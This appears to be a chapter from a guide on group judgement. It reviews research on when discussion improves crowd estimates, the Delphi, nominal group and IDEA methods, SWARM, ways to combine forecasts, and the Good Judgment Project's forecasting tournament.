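The strongest evidence that discussion can improve the combined estimate comes from a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, gave answer sheets to 5,180 members of the audience. The speaker read out eight questions, and everyone had 20 seconds to answer each one alone. Groups of five people sitting together then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Everyone then answered all eight again in private. The main comparison uses the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people.

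The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. But the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of three or more groups. A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups' combined answer was no more accurate than the average of their ten members' first answers.

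A single discussion group can be less accurate than a large crowd of people answering alone, even if the average of several groups is more accurate. Suppose people who answer alone share an error of 10. Averaging can't remove it, so even a huge crowd has a squared error of about 100. Suppose discussion reduces the shared error to 6, but the groups' errors vary around 6 with a variance of 200. One group then has an expected squared error of 36 + 200 = 236, while the average of four independent groups has 36 + 50 = 86.

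The data fit this account. Group answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, although the evidence for this was not strong. After discussion, answers became more similar within groups but more different between them. Taking one revised answer from each of five groups therefore worked better than taking five from the same group, and it also beat the average of all the first answers. A second chance to think can't explain the improvement, because it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions nobody had discussed.

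Navajas and colleagues also tried seven formulas for combining the five members' first answers, including the median and a rule that follows the most confident member. The groups' own answers were more accurate than those from any of the formulas. In a follow-up with 100 students in a laboratory, the average of four group answers was again more accurate than the average of the original 5,180 individuals' answers, and participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

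The comparison may still overstate the benefit of discussion. The researchers removed extreme answers, but their benchmark for the large crowd was an ordinary average, and the Zurich data show that an average can be far off when guesses are lopsided. The median of the 1,400 answers might have been harder to beat. The questions also tested general knowledge, where one person's half-remembered fact can help a lot.

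Forecasts are a harder test because nobody can remember the answer. In *Democratic Forecast* (2022), Dezecache and colleagues found that small groups of ordinary people also predicted future events better than individuals, and that two group forecasts combined were more accurate than 100 individual ones. Forecasting tournaments have tested teams over much longer periods.

### Who moves the group

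In a conversation, some people influence the result more than others. In one simple model, each person revises their first estimate by taking a weighted average of it and the first estimates of the people they listen to. After enough rounds, the group settles on a weighted average of its first estimates, in which the estimates of the most influential people count most.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested the effect of influence by controlling whose estimates people could see. In the decentralised networks, everyone saw the same number of other people's estimates, and the group's average tended to improve because more accurate people revised their estimates less and so pulled the others towards them. In the centralised networks, everyone saw the estimates of one central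 person, and the average improved only if that person pulled it towards the truth.

An open discussion resembles a centralised network because a talkative or persuasive member can dominate it. Suppose five people estimate that a repair will take 5, 6, 7, 8 and 19 days, an average of 9. If the true answer is 7, four of the five estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth, so a randomly chosen dominant speaker has an 80% chance of pulling the group in the right direction. If the true answer is 10, only one estimate is on the same side as the truth, and the chance is 20%. Becker's rule is therefore that open discussion will probably help if more than half of the first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth, and will probably hurt if fewer than half are.

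Becker and colleagues recruited 4,000 people online and put them in groups of 20, with each group answering one question. Half of the groups chatted freely for three minutes. In the other half, people spent the same time looking at each other's numerical answers and revising their own.

| Data | Form of discussion | Average improved when most first estimates lay on the truth's side | Average improved otherwise |
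|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment by Gürçay and colleagues | 90 seconds of chat | 66% of groups | 36% |
| New experiment | Three minutes of chat | 69% of groups | 40% |

Groups were also more likely to improve if their most talkative member's first estimate was on the right side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the position of the first estimates made little difference.

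The rule helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed, because their results depended partly on which questions the researchers asked. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people, likewise found that the effect of influence depends on how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are spread. A 2012 theoretical paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, had already called the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined", because the answer depends on the crowd's starting diversity and accuracy.

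The rule is hard to apply because an organiser usually does not know whether the truth is above or below the crowd's average. The best substitute is a set of similar past questions whose answers are now known. If a few huge guesses usually pulled the average above the truth on those questions, discussion is likely to help with the next question of that kind, but using the median may fix the same problem without discussion.

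The new experiment also weakens the case for exchanging only numbers, a method that had looked reliable in 2017. Exchanging numbers improved the average in 45% of groups and free discussion improved it in 54%, but neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

### Yes-or-no questions

People who exchange estimates can compromise on a value between them, which isn't possible in a yes-or-no vote. Members of the majority see mostly agreement and rarely change sides, so most of those who switch come from the minority, and the majority grows whether or not it is right.

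In 60 trials by Becker and colleagues, groups of 20 people voted on a question, saw how the others had voted and voted again. One question was whether the share of Americans who think science and technology improve our lives is above or below 60%. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that started with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that started with a wrong one. People who were wrong changed their votes more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to reverse the wrong majorities.

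When discussion enlarges a majority that is already wrong, the group's decision doesn't change, so the main harm is false confidence. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53% before discussion to 74% after it. A manager might reasonably have asked for more evidence after the first vote, but would probably have acted on the second.

Exchanging estimates before a vote may not help. In the paper's example, a team is deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build its own, which would actually cost less. The team's average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% of the members want to buy. After discussion, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% want to buy. Members with very high estimates have lowered them, but not below $100,000, while two members with estimates just under $100,000 have moved towards the group and now estimate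 more than that.

Becker and colleagues checked this against three earlier experiments by turning people's estimates into imaginary votes at many different thresholds. In 76% to 84% of cases, their model correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink. They recommend that members answer independently when a group must decide by voting. That advice fits questions where people only have hunches to exchange, but it fits less well when someone can prove the answer, because that person can persuade the majority.

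Voting in sequence also affects accuracy. *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, by Yang and Grenier, discusses experiments by Frey and van de Rijt in which people answered one after another and could see the earlier answers. More individuals were right than when people answered alone, but fewer groups had a correct majority.

Hearing other people's answers can make more individuals right while making fewer group majorities right. Suppose there are three groups of three, each with two members who would be right on their own. Six of the nine people are right, and so are all three majorities. If they answer in turn instead, a correct member might speak first in two of the groups and everyone follows. In the third, the wrong member speaks first and wins over one of the others. Seven of the nine people are now right, but only two of the three majorities are.

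In Yang and Grenier's model, moderate influence makes the majority more reliable on easy questions when everyone answers at the same time, and less reliable when people answer in turn. Both effects reverse on questions where most people's first instinct is wrong. These results come from simulations, though the model reproduces the main patterns in four published experiments. An organiser can avoid the risk from early speakers with almost no extra effort by collecting all the answers before showing any of them.

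### When the confident members are right

Groups tend to listen to confident people, which helps only if those people know more. In *Wise teamwork* (2021), Silver, Mellers and Tetlock studied 969 face-to-face discussions of numerical questions in two laboratory experiments. They measured whether the more accurate members were also the more confident ones before the discussion. Groups where this was true were more likely to improve by talking, while the others ended up with less accurate answers. The researchers call this property "collective confidence calibration", which is different from the calibration of probability forecasts.

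An organiser can use a few practice questions to check whether a group's more confident members are also more accurate, though members who are accurate about geography may be confident and wrong about share prices. Confidence after a discussion is a poor guide to accuracy, since students in a Zurich study became more confident while their groups' error hardly changed.

Talking can also make people less open to further information. In a study by Minson and Mueller, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, people working in pairs were more confident than people working alone and less willing to take outside advice. The pairs' first estimates were slightly more accurate, but the individuals caught up by listening to others. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt replied that groups should give outside opinions less weight, since their own answer already combines several views. That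 is right in principle, but these pairs gave the advice too little weight, and would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to it.

In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick examined when pairs benefit from discussion. On questions with a very wide range of possible answers, discussion beat averaging the partners' separate estimates because it caught enormous mistakes. On questions with a natural limit, such as percentages, it did about as well as averaging. But accuracy fell sharply on both kinds of question if the partners started talking before each had made a private estimate, because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

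### Are some groups better at everything?

If some groups are good at every kind of task, an organiser could look for those groups and worry less about when to let them talk. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that such a general ability exists. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. It was only weakly related to members' individual intelligence, and more closely related to how evenly they took turns to speak and how well they could read emotions from photographs of eyes.

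Other researchers disputed both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and found little support for a single general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking didn't predict performance. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 samples covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together matters more than its members' individual skills.

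The larger sample strengthens the evidence that some groups do better across a range of tasks, but Woolley and her collaborators supplied much of that evidence, and the cause is still disputed. Even if groups that take equal turns perform better, requiring equal turns may not improve performance. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) found that groups do well when members' influence matches their skill, which is not the same as equal influence. In its simulations, pooling separate answers beat discussion when members were about equally skilled. Equal turns are a sensible precaution against a talkative member who knows no more than the rest, but if one member is an expert, the others should mostly listen.

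### A procedure for deciding

1. Collect a private answer and a confidence rating from everyone before showing anyone else's. Several experiments have replicated the finding that visible early answers sway later ones. The finding that pairs do much worse without private first estimates comes from a single paper.
2. Ask whether members are likely to know different facts or be able to show each other their mistakes. If not, combine the private answers and stop there. This step rests on the arithmetic of correlated errors and not on a replicated experiment.
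3. If they do know different facts, have them write those facts down before anyone states a preference. Researchers have replicated the problem of unshared facts many times, but that doesn't establish that this remedy solves it.
4. If the answer is a number, hold several separate discussions in groups of about five and combine the results. This has worked in an auditorium, in a laboratory and with forecasts, but the research teams overlapped.
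5. If the answer is yes or no, use the private votes as the measure of support, even if people talk afterwards. The growth of the majority appeared in one direct experiment and in reanalyses of three others.
6. If the community will answer many similar questions, try both methods on some whose answers are already known. Compare the error of the combined answer before and after discussion, and check whether the confident and talkative members are the accurate ones. The evidence on confidence comes from one team's two experiments. Becker's rule held in an older dataset and a new experiment, but no independent team has repeated that test.

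## Running a structured discussion and combining the answers

The Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol are all forms of structured discussion in which people answer privately, exchange views, and then answer privately again. They differ mainly in how people exchange views. Delphi panels exchange anonymous notes, groups using the nominal group technique talk round a table, and IDEA groups read each other's anonymous answers before they talk. Each step guards against a particular fault of ordinary meetings, so an organiser should know what a step is for before cutting it to save time.

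### The Delphi method

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as an aid to analysis during the Cold War, according to *Improving deliberation*, on the Jason Collins blog. An exercise to estimate, say, how many people will use a new bus route runs as follows:

1. The organiser questions each member separately, and each replies with an estimate and reasons. The first person to speak can't sway the others, because nobody speaks.
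2. The organiser removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and comments. Members can't defer to a senior colleague, and they can change their minds without losing face.
3. Everyone reads the summary and answers again. A fact that only one member knew can now reach the rest, and people who misread the question can correct themselves.
4. The organiser repeats this for a number of rounds fixed in advance. Stubborn members then can't win by outlasting the others.
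5. The organiser takes the median of the final answers. Nobody has to agree with it, and one absurd estimate hardly moves it.

Collins (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, calls the method "a secret ballot plus reasons". The reasons matter because anonymity alone doesn't stop people from copying. Students in the Zurich experiment moved towards each other's numbers without knowing whose they were. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, also warn that Delphi may lead to conformity. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking the people furthest from the median to explain their answers, so that the others have an argument to consider as well as a number.

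People also tend to give only the reasons that support their own answer. Collins mentions a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the researchers never saw anyone volunteer information against the outcome they preferred. A Delphi form with only the question "why do you think so?" invites the same one-sidedness. Adding "what is the best reason to think you are wrong?" makes the form only one line longer.

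In most tests, Delphi has done better than the method it was compared with. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, cite a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi beat unstructured discussion in five studies and lost in one. A later review by Rowe and Wright, summarised on Jason Collins's blog, found Delphi better than pooling separate answers in 12 of 14 studies.

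A count of wins doesn't show how large they were, and in one experiment by Janet Sniezek they were small. Groups of five students forecast the next month's sales at a campus shop. Compared with the average of the members' first estimates, Delphi reduced the error by 2.3%, talking until everyone agreed reduced it by 0.8%, and submitting the estimate of the member they judged best reduced it by 7.5%. The last method would have done better still if the chosen members had kept their first estimates, because moving towards the group's average raised their error by 8.5%. This was a single forecasting task with students, so other groups may not spot their best member as well.

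### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, is a discussion with silent stages before and after it. It differs from a nominal group, whose members never talk.

Members of a group that is collecting ideas first write them down in silence. They all write at once, so nobody loses an idea while waiting to speak, which was the main problem in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming groups. The members then take turns reading out one idea each until the lists run out, while somebody writes every idea where all can see it. Turn-taking gives quiet members as much room as talkative ones. Nobody may comment yet, so the group can't spend all its time on the first suggestion. Next, the members clarify what each idea means. Finally, they rank their favourites in private, so nobody has to oppose the boss publicly, and the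 organiser adds up the ranks.

A total score can hide disagreement. Suppose five members each give 5 points to their favourite idea, 4 to the next and so on down to 1. An idea that three members rank first and two leave off their lists scores 15, and so does an idea that all five rank third. The organiser should keep the individual rankings and look at both ideas again, especially if the group wants an outstanding idea rather than an acceptable one.

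For numerical questions, the technique becomes "estimate, talk, estimate", in which members write down an estimate, discuss it and write down another, and the organiser combines the final ones. An online community can replace the silent writing and turn-taking with a deadline, and hide members' entries from each other until it passes.

### Four methods on the same questions

Graefe and Armstrong compared ordinary meetings with three alternatives. They assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 per method, most with four to six members. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900.

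| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Questions clearly better than a meeting | Questions clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences were small enough to be due to chance, though with 11 groups per method the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Only Delphi clearly beat the average of its own members' first answers. Some of that gain could have come from switching to the median rather than from the discussion, because Graefe and Armstrong used the median of the final answers but the mean of the first ones.

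Structured methods also had little chance to outperform meetings, because the students mostly drew on the same general knowledge and none of them outranked the others. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when members hold different information or fear contradicting a superior. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

Participants liked the nominal group technique best and the market least. Delphi members reported the most disagreement, yet had the most confidence in their group's answers. These reactions matter if a community has to accept the result, but they don't show which method is more accurate. Earlier studies comparing the accuracy of the two structured discussions had mixed results. One from 1973 found the nominal group technique more accurate than Delphi, but two later ones found no difference, so an organiser can reasonably choose between them on practical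 grounds. Delphi works across time zones because, unlike the nominal group technique, it doesn't need everyone present at once.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a modified Delphi in which participants talk to each other directly between rounds of estimates, usually in groups of four to seven with a facilitator.

| Step | What happens | Fault it should prevent |
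|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each member studies the question alone and gives a low estimate, a high estimate and a best estimate, with reasons | Fixing on someone else's number; overconfidence |
| Discuss | Members see all the answers without names, then question the reasons and the evidence | Facts that stay unshared; different readings of the question |
| Estimate | Each member answers again in private | Pressure to agree |
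| Aggregate | The organiser combines the second answers by formula | A forceful member deciding the result |

Facilitators ask for the low and high estimates before the best one because thinking about both extremes should bring counter-arguments to mind. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there is also evidence against this ordering.

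For quantities, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends a four-step version to conservation researchers. After giving low, high and best estimates, each person states how confident they are that the truth lies in their range. The organiser can then convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose somebody estimates 30 dolphins in a bay, with a range of 20 to 50 and 60% confidence. To get a rough 80% range, the organiser stretches each side by 80 ÷ 60, which gives about 17 to 57. Without this step, a cautious person's wide range and a careless person's narrow one might look like a disagreement about the number of dolphins.

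The discussion isn't meant to produce agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used IDEA to gather and rank emerging issues. They scored the issues privately, discussed them, and scored them again. They used the discussion to share information and settle what the terms meant, without seeking a consensus. The same procedure would suit a community choosing among its own ideas.

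Facilitators can also tell the group which member is the expert on which part of the problem, which helped to bring out unshared information in a 1995 study by Stasser and colleagues. The evidence is mixed on appointing a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. Collins explains that people discount objections from someone who is only playing a part, so it may be better to find a member who really disagrees.

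Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the protocol on world events, and it performed well against a simple average and a prediction market. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The trial shows that an organiser can run the whole procedure remotely.

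### Predicting which findings will replicate

The largest use of IDEA so far is the repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne. Researchers who repeat a published study often fail to get the same result, and repeating studies is expensive, so DARPA funded a cheaper first check in which people judge how likely a finding is to replicate. Over 18 months, 550 people used the repliCATS website to assess 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences.

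In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested the method on 25 claims that others had already tried to replicate. They recruited 25 people around a psychology conference in 2019 and split them into five groups, and every group judged every claim. Participants spent about 15 minutes per claim reading and answering alone, and about 15 more discussing it face to face.

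The average final forecast was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). A randomly chosen claim that had replicated had a 94% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that had not. Surveys and prediction markets in earlier projects were right on 61% to 86% of claims, so IDEA did about as well as the best of them, though the comparison is loose because the projects used different claims. With only 25 claims, the method's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

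Fraser and colleagues advise caution for other reasons. Most of the claims and most of the participants came from psychology. The replication results were already public, so some participants may have known them. The researchers had left out ten claims that had attracted media attention, and facilitators asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of that discussion, but neither precaution could rule out the influence of a result that someone only partly remembered.

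Because everyone answered twice, Wintle and colleagues could measure what changed after the discussion. Of 625 individual forecasts, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Participants' Brier scores, which ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25 before the discussion, fell by 0.03 on average. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate.

That gain is useful for individuals, but the pooled forecast may not have improved, just as the crowd's answer didn't improve in the Zurich experiment. Nobody in the repliCATS test answered twice without a discussion, so part of the gain may come from answering a second time. Earlier experiments suggest this part is small, at least on general-knowledge questions.

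The procedure also takes a lot of time. Five people spend half an hour on each claim, which adds up to two and a half hours of work, mostly by volunteers. Remote groups fitted more easily into people's schedules, but members in distant time zones could only exchange comments over several days, which weakened the discussion. The process does have a definite end, which Fraser and colleagues contrast with the "consensus by fatigue" of reviewers who have to agree.

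### When the result is a report

Two explanations of how a bombing happened can't be averaged by a formula the way forecasts can. SWARM, another University of Melbourne project, addresses this problem with an online platform for groups that have to write a reasoned report. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it.

SWARM's designers call their method "contending analyses". Any member can write a rival draft instead of editing a shared one. Others comment on the drafts, rate them, suggest changes and add evidence, and the team submits the highest-rated draft. Eight to Late's *Collaborative reasoning in the age of Covid* (2020) describes a screen with the problem on the left, drafts and resources in the middle and a live chat on the right. Members can use a collection of reasoning techniques, but don't have to. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, teams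 have 5 to 50 members, and a small core usually does most of the writing while the rest review, edit or find sources.

Rival drafts should prevent the first author's view from shaping everything that follows. Tim van Gelder, one of the project's leaders, explains in the University of Melbourne's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable* that usually one analyst writes a draft and colleagues comment on it, so the report keeps that analyst's perspective. SWARM also lets members work under pseudonyms, so people judge a draft without knowing its author's rank. Van Gelder told GCN (2017), a magazine about government technology, that the main aim was a well-reasoned analysis, "not rational consensus".

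The main test compared reports that professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their normal tools. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) puts the difference in quality of reasoning at 1.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report was better than about 91% of the others. This is a very large effect, but it comes from the platform's developers, and the test didn't measure whether the analysts' conclusions were correct. It also tested SWARM's features together, so it can't show whether the rival drafts, the pseudonyms or the extra readers made the difference. Hunt Lab's *Augmented Citizen Intelligence* reports that teams from the public outperformed professional analysts in the project's studies.

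SWARM's first real assignment, in April 2020, was harder. More than a hundred Australian academics had three weeks to write a plan for the country's recovery from COVID-19. IARPA says they collaborated through SWARM, but van Gelder's fuller account, in Eight to Late, is less flattering. The organisers expected teams to form by themselves around nine topics, but late in the second week some topics had too few people and other teams needed prodding. One of the project's chairs called video meetings to plan the remaining work, and the teams finished mostly by emailing Word documents, partly because SWARM could not track changes. The platform had been good for sharing ideas across topics and starting drafts, but people still had to assign the work and finish the text.

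In *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, a thesis van Gelder co-supervised, Wright (2020) tested SWARM in a government workplace and in a public contest. SWARM supported most aspects of teamwork but was weak in accountability, efficiency and communication. Wright concluded that it was more ready for training analysts than for use in their daily work.

Teaching people a reasoning technique doesn't guarantee better judgements either. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports an experiment in which one group of analysts learned to list rival hypotheses and check each piece of evidence against them. They were slightly less accurate than analysts who had no such training. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, and then averaging them across analysts, helped much more, reducing the error by 61%. As an example of the adjustment, if someone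 gives 50%, 40% and 30% to three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the total is 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 gives about 42%, 33% and 25%.

### Means, medians and weights

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes between having a group agree on an answer and using a formula to combine the members' separate answers. The formulas below combine four forecasts of 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The last column shows the result if the first person misreads the question and says 5% instead of 60%. In the formulas, *p* is a forecast written as a fraction, *n* is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm.

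| Rule | Formula | 60, 70, 70, 80 | 5, 70, 70, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of *p* ÷ *n* | 70% | 56% |
| Median | middle value, or the mean of the middle two | 70% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | mean after dropping equally many answers from each end | 70% | 70% |
| Weighted mean | sum of *w* × *p*, where the weights *w* add up to 1 | 72.5% | 63% |
| Mean log-odds | *L* = mean of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*L*)) | 70.5% | 51% |
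| Extremised log-odds | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × *L*)) | 79% | 51% |

The mean uses everyone's answer, including mistaken ones. The median is less affected by mistakes but doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle. As a compromise, an organiser might use a trimmed mean, for example by dropping the two highest and two lowest of 20 answers and averaging the other 16.

Weighting can help when some members are reliably better than others. The four people in the table have past Brier scores of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, and their weights are proportional to 1 divided by the score. The last person therefore has 42% of the total weight and pulls the result towards 80%. An older approach, Roger Cooke's "classical method", sets the weights by testing experts on questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

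A good record may be luck. Wintle and colleagues say that Brier scores are unstable when a person has answered fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions, so a new community should weight everyone's answers equally at first. Other signs of skill are weaker. In their experiment, each extra correct answer on a 22-question quiz about statistics and research methods was associated with a final Brier score only about 0.006 lower. People who gave a wider range of reasons were also more accurate, but the researchers devised that measure during the project and it needs a new test.

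An organiser should choose the formula before the outcomes are known. If they try a dozen formulas on 25 questions, one will probably look excellent by chance. Partly for this reason, the repliCATS researchers published several of their formulas in advance.

### Log-odds and extremising

Averaging log-odds treats probabilities as measures of evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and so adds to their logarithm. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much evidence as going from 50% to 51%, although both are increases of one percentage point.

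The four forecasts have log-odds of 0.405, 0.847, 0.847 and 1.386. Their mean is 0.872, which converts back to 70.5%. The ordinary mean is almost the same because the forecasts are close together and far from 0% and 100%. If one person says 50% and another says 99%, the ordinary mean is 74.5%, but the mean log-odds converts to 91%. The log-odds method is better if the confident person has strong evidence and worse if they are overconfident. Someone who says 100% has infinite log-odds and would outvote everyone else, so the organiser has to set a limit, such as 1% to 99%.

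Extremising means pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. Multiplying the mean log-odds of 0.872 by 1.5 gives 1.307, or about 79%. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, extremised more strongly. *Better forecasting*, on the Jason Collins blog, gives the example of moving 70% to 85%, a multiplier of about 2.

The argument for doing so is that each person knows only part of the evidence and so is rightly cautious. Suppose an event looks equally likely to happen or not until four people each find a different, independent clue. Each clue alone justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Someone who had all four clues would multiply the four odds together, get about 30 to 1, and forecast 97%. The average of the four forecasts is still 70%, because averaging doesn't add up the evidence.

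Now suppose all four people read the same newspaper article. They have only one clue between them, so the right answer is 70%, and any multiplier above 1 makes the forecast worse. In this simple model, the correct multiplier ranges from 1, when everyone has the same information, to the number of people, when no one's information overlaps. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the organiser can't use them to tell which multiplier is right.

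The usual formula also assumes that people would say 50% if they had no evidence. Suppose instead that events of this kind happen 20% of the time, and four people each find an independent clue that raises their forecast to 30%. Together the clues justify a forecast of about 68%, but a multiplier of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 30% to 22%. When a good base rate is available, the organiser should push the forecast away from that rate rather than from 50%.

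Once people have shared their clues in a discussion, their second answers should already be more extreme, so a multiplier that suited their first answers would count the same evidence twice. It would do even more harm in groups that, like those in Zurich, had become more confident but no more accurate. The best way to choose a multiplier is to use the community's own record. The organiser can test several on past questions, separately for first and second answers, keep those that give the lowest Brier scores and check them on new questions.

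### When the majority is wrong

None of these formulas helps much when most people share a mistake. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that sometimes helps in that case. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people gave it than the crowd predicted.

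The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and better known. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. 65 say yes, and they expect 85% of the others to agree. The 35 who say no know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 70, or about 80%, which leaves about 20% for "no". The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because 35% chose it.

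The rule works here because people who know the right answer also know about the mistake, but the people making it don't realise they might be wrong. Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks.

The "surprisingly popular" rule can fail when a minority is wrong and the majority hardly knows it exists. Suppose 10% of a community believes a false rumour and expects 20% of people to agree, while the other 90% expects only 2% to believe it. The average prediction is just under 4%, which is less than the actual 10%, so the rule selects the rumour. Organisers should therefore treat the result as a reason to ask the minority for its evidence. They also have to collect the predictions before showing any totals, or people will report what they have seen.

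### Records to keep

An organiser who saves only the final answer can never find out whether the discussion was worth holding. For each person and question, the records should include:

- the private first answer, with its range and the time it arrived;
- the reasons for that answer;
- the answers and comments the person saw before revising;
- the private second answer, including answers that did not change;
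- the reason for any change;
- the outcome, once it is known.

People's reasons for changing their answers are the hardest to collect. On the main question about replication, repliCATS participants gave written reasons for 84% of their first answers but only 60% of their second ones, and one entry was just the word "unchanged". A short menu with options such as "I learned a new fact", "I had misread the question" and "the others seemed confident" would probably get more replies. The last option would be a warning sign of herding.

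Chat logs can show reasoning that final reports leave out. Saletta, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, read the saved SWARM chats of 34 trainee analysts who were deciding whether four fictional bombing suspects were terrorists. The chats showed that the analysts reached their conclusions by proposing short stories about what each suspect might have done and testing these against the evidence.

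With these records, the organiser can calculate the members' average Brier score and the pooled forecast's Brier score, both before and after the discussion. If only the members' average improves, the discussion has educated people without improving the community's answer. To separate the effect of discussion from that of reconsidering an answer, the organiser can have people answer some randomly chosen questions twice without discussing them.

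Discussion also takes time. In the repliCATS test, people spent about as long discussing a claim as they had spent studying it alone, so five people who did both used as much time as ten who only studied it. A fair test therefore compares the pooled answers of five people after discussion with the pooled answers of ten people before it. The published repliCATS data allow this comparison, because five groups judged the same 25 claims.

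## Using forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

The Good Judgment Project gave people months to forecast events, whereas most experiments on discussion give them a few minutes to answer a question of fact. The project competed against four other university groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011, and won. *Forecasting Tournaments* credits the win to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The project's researchers could separate some of these causes because they ran randomised experiments on their forecasters during the tournament.

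### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

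The researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to join a team of up to 25 that talked on a website, or to trade in a prediction market. They also gave some people about 45 minutes of training. The more effective of two courses taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average any estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence.

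The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who forecasts 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Condition | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
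| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Team of top forecasters | – | – | – | 0.19 |

Training reduced forecasting error by 8% to 13%, which is a lot given that it took 45 minutes and had to last most of a year. Working in a team reduced error by 17% to 22%. Seeing other people's forecasts without discussing them also helped, but less.

The team effect can't be credited to discussion alone, because team members were also taught to give constructive criticism and explain their forecasts, and they updated their forecasts slightly more often. The scores in the table are also for individuals. As the Zurich students showed, individuals can become more accurate while their pooled answer stays the same, so an organiser can't judge from the table alone whether teams improve the forecast that the community publishes.

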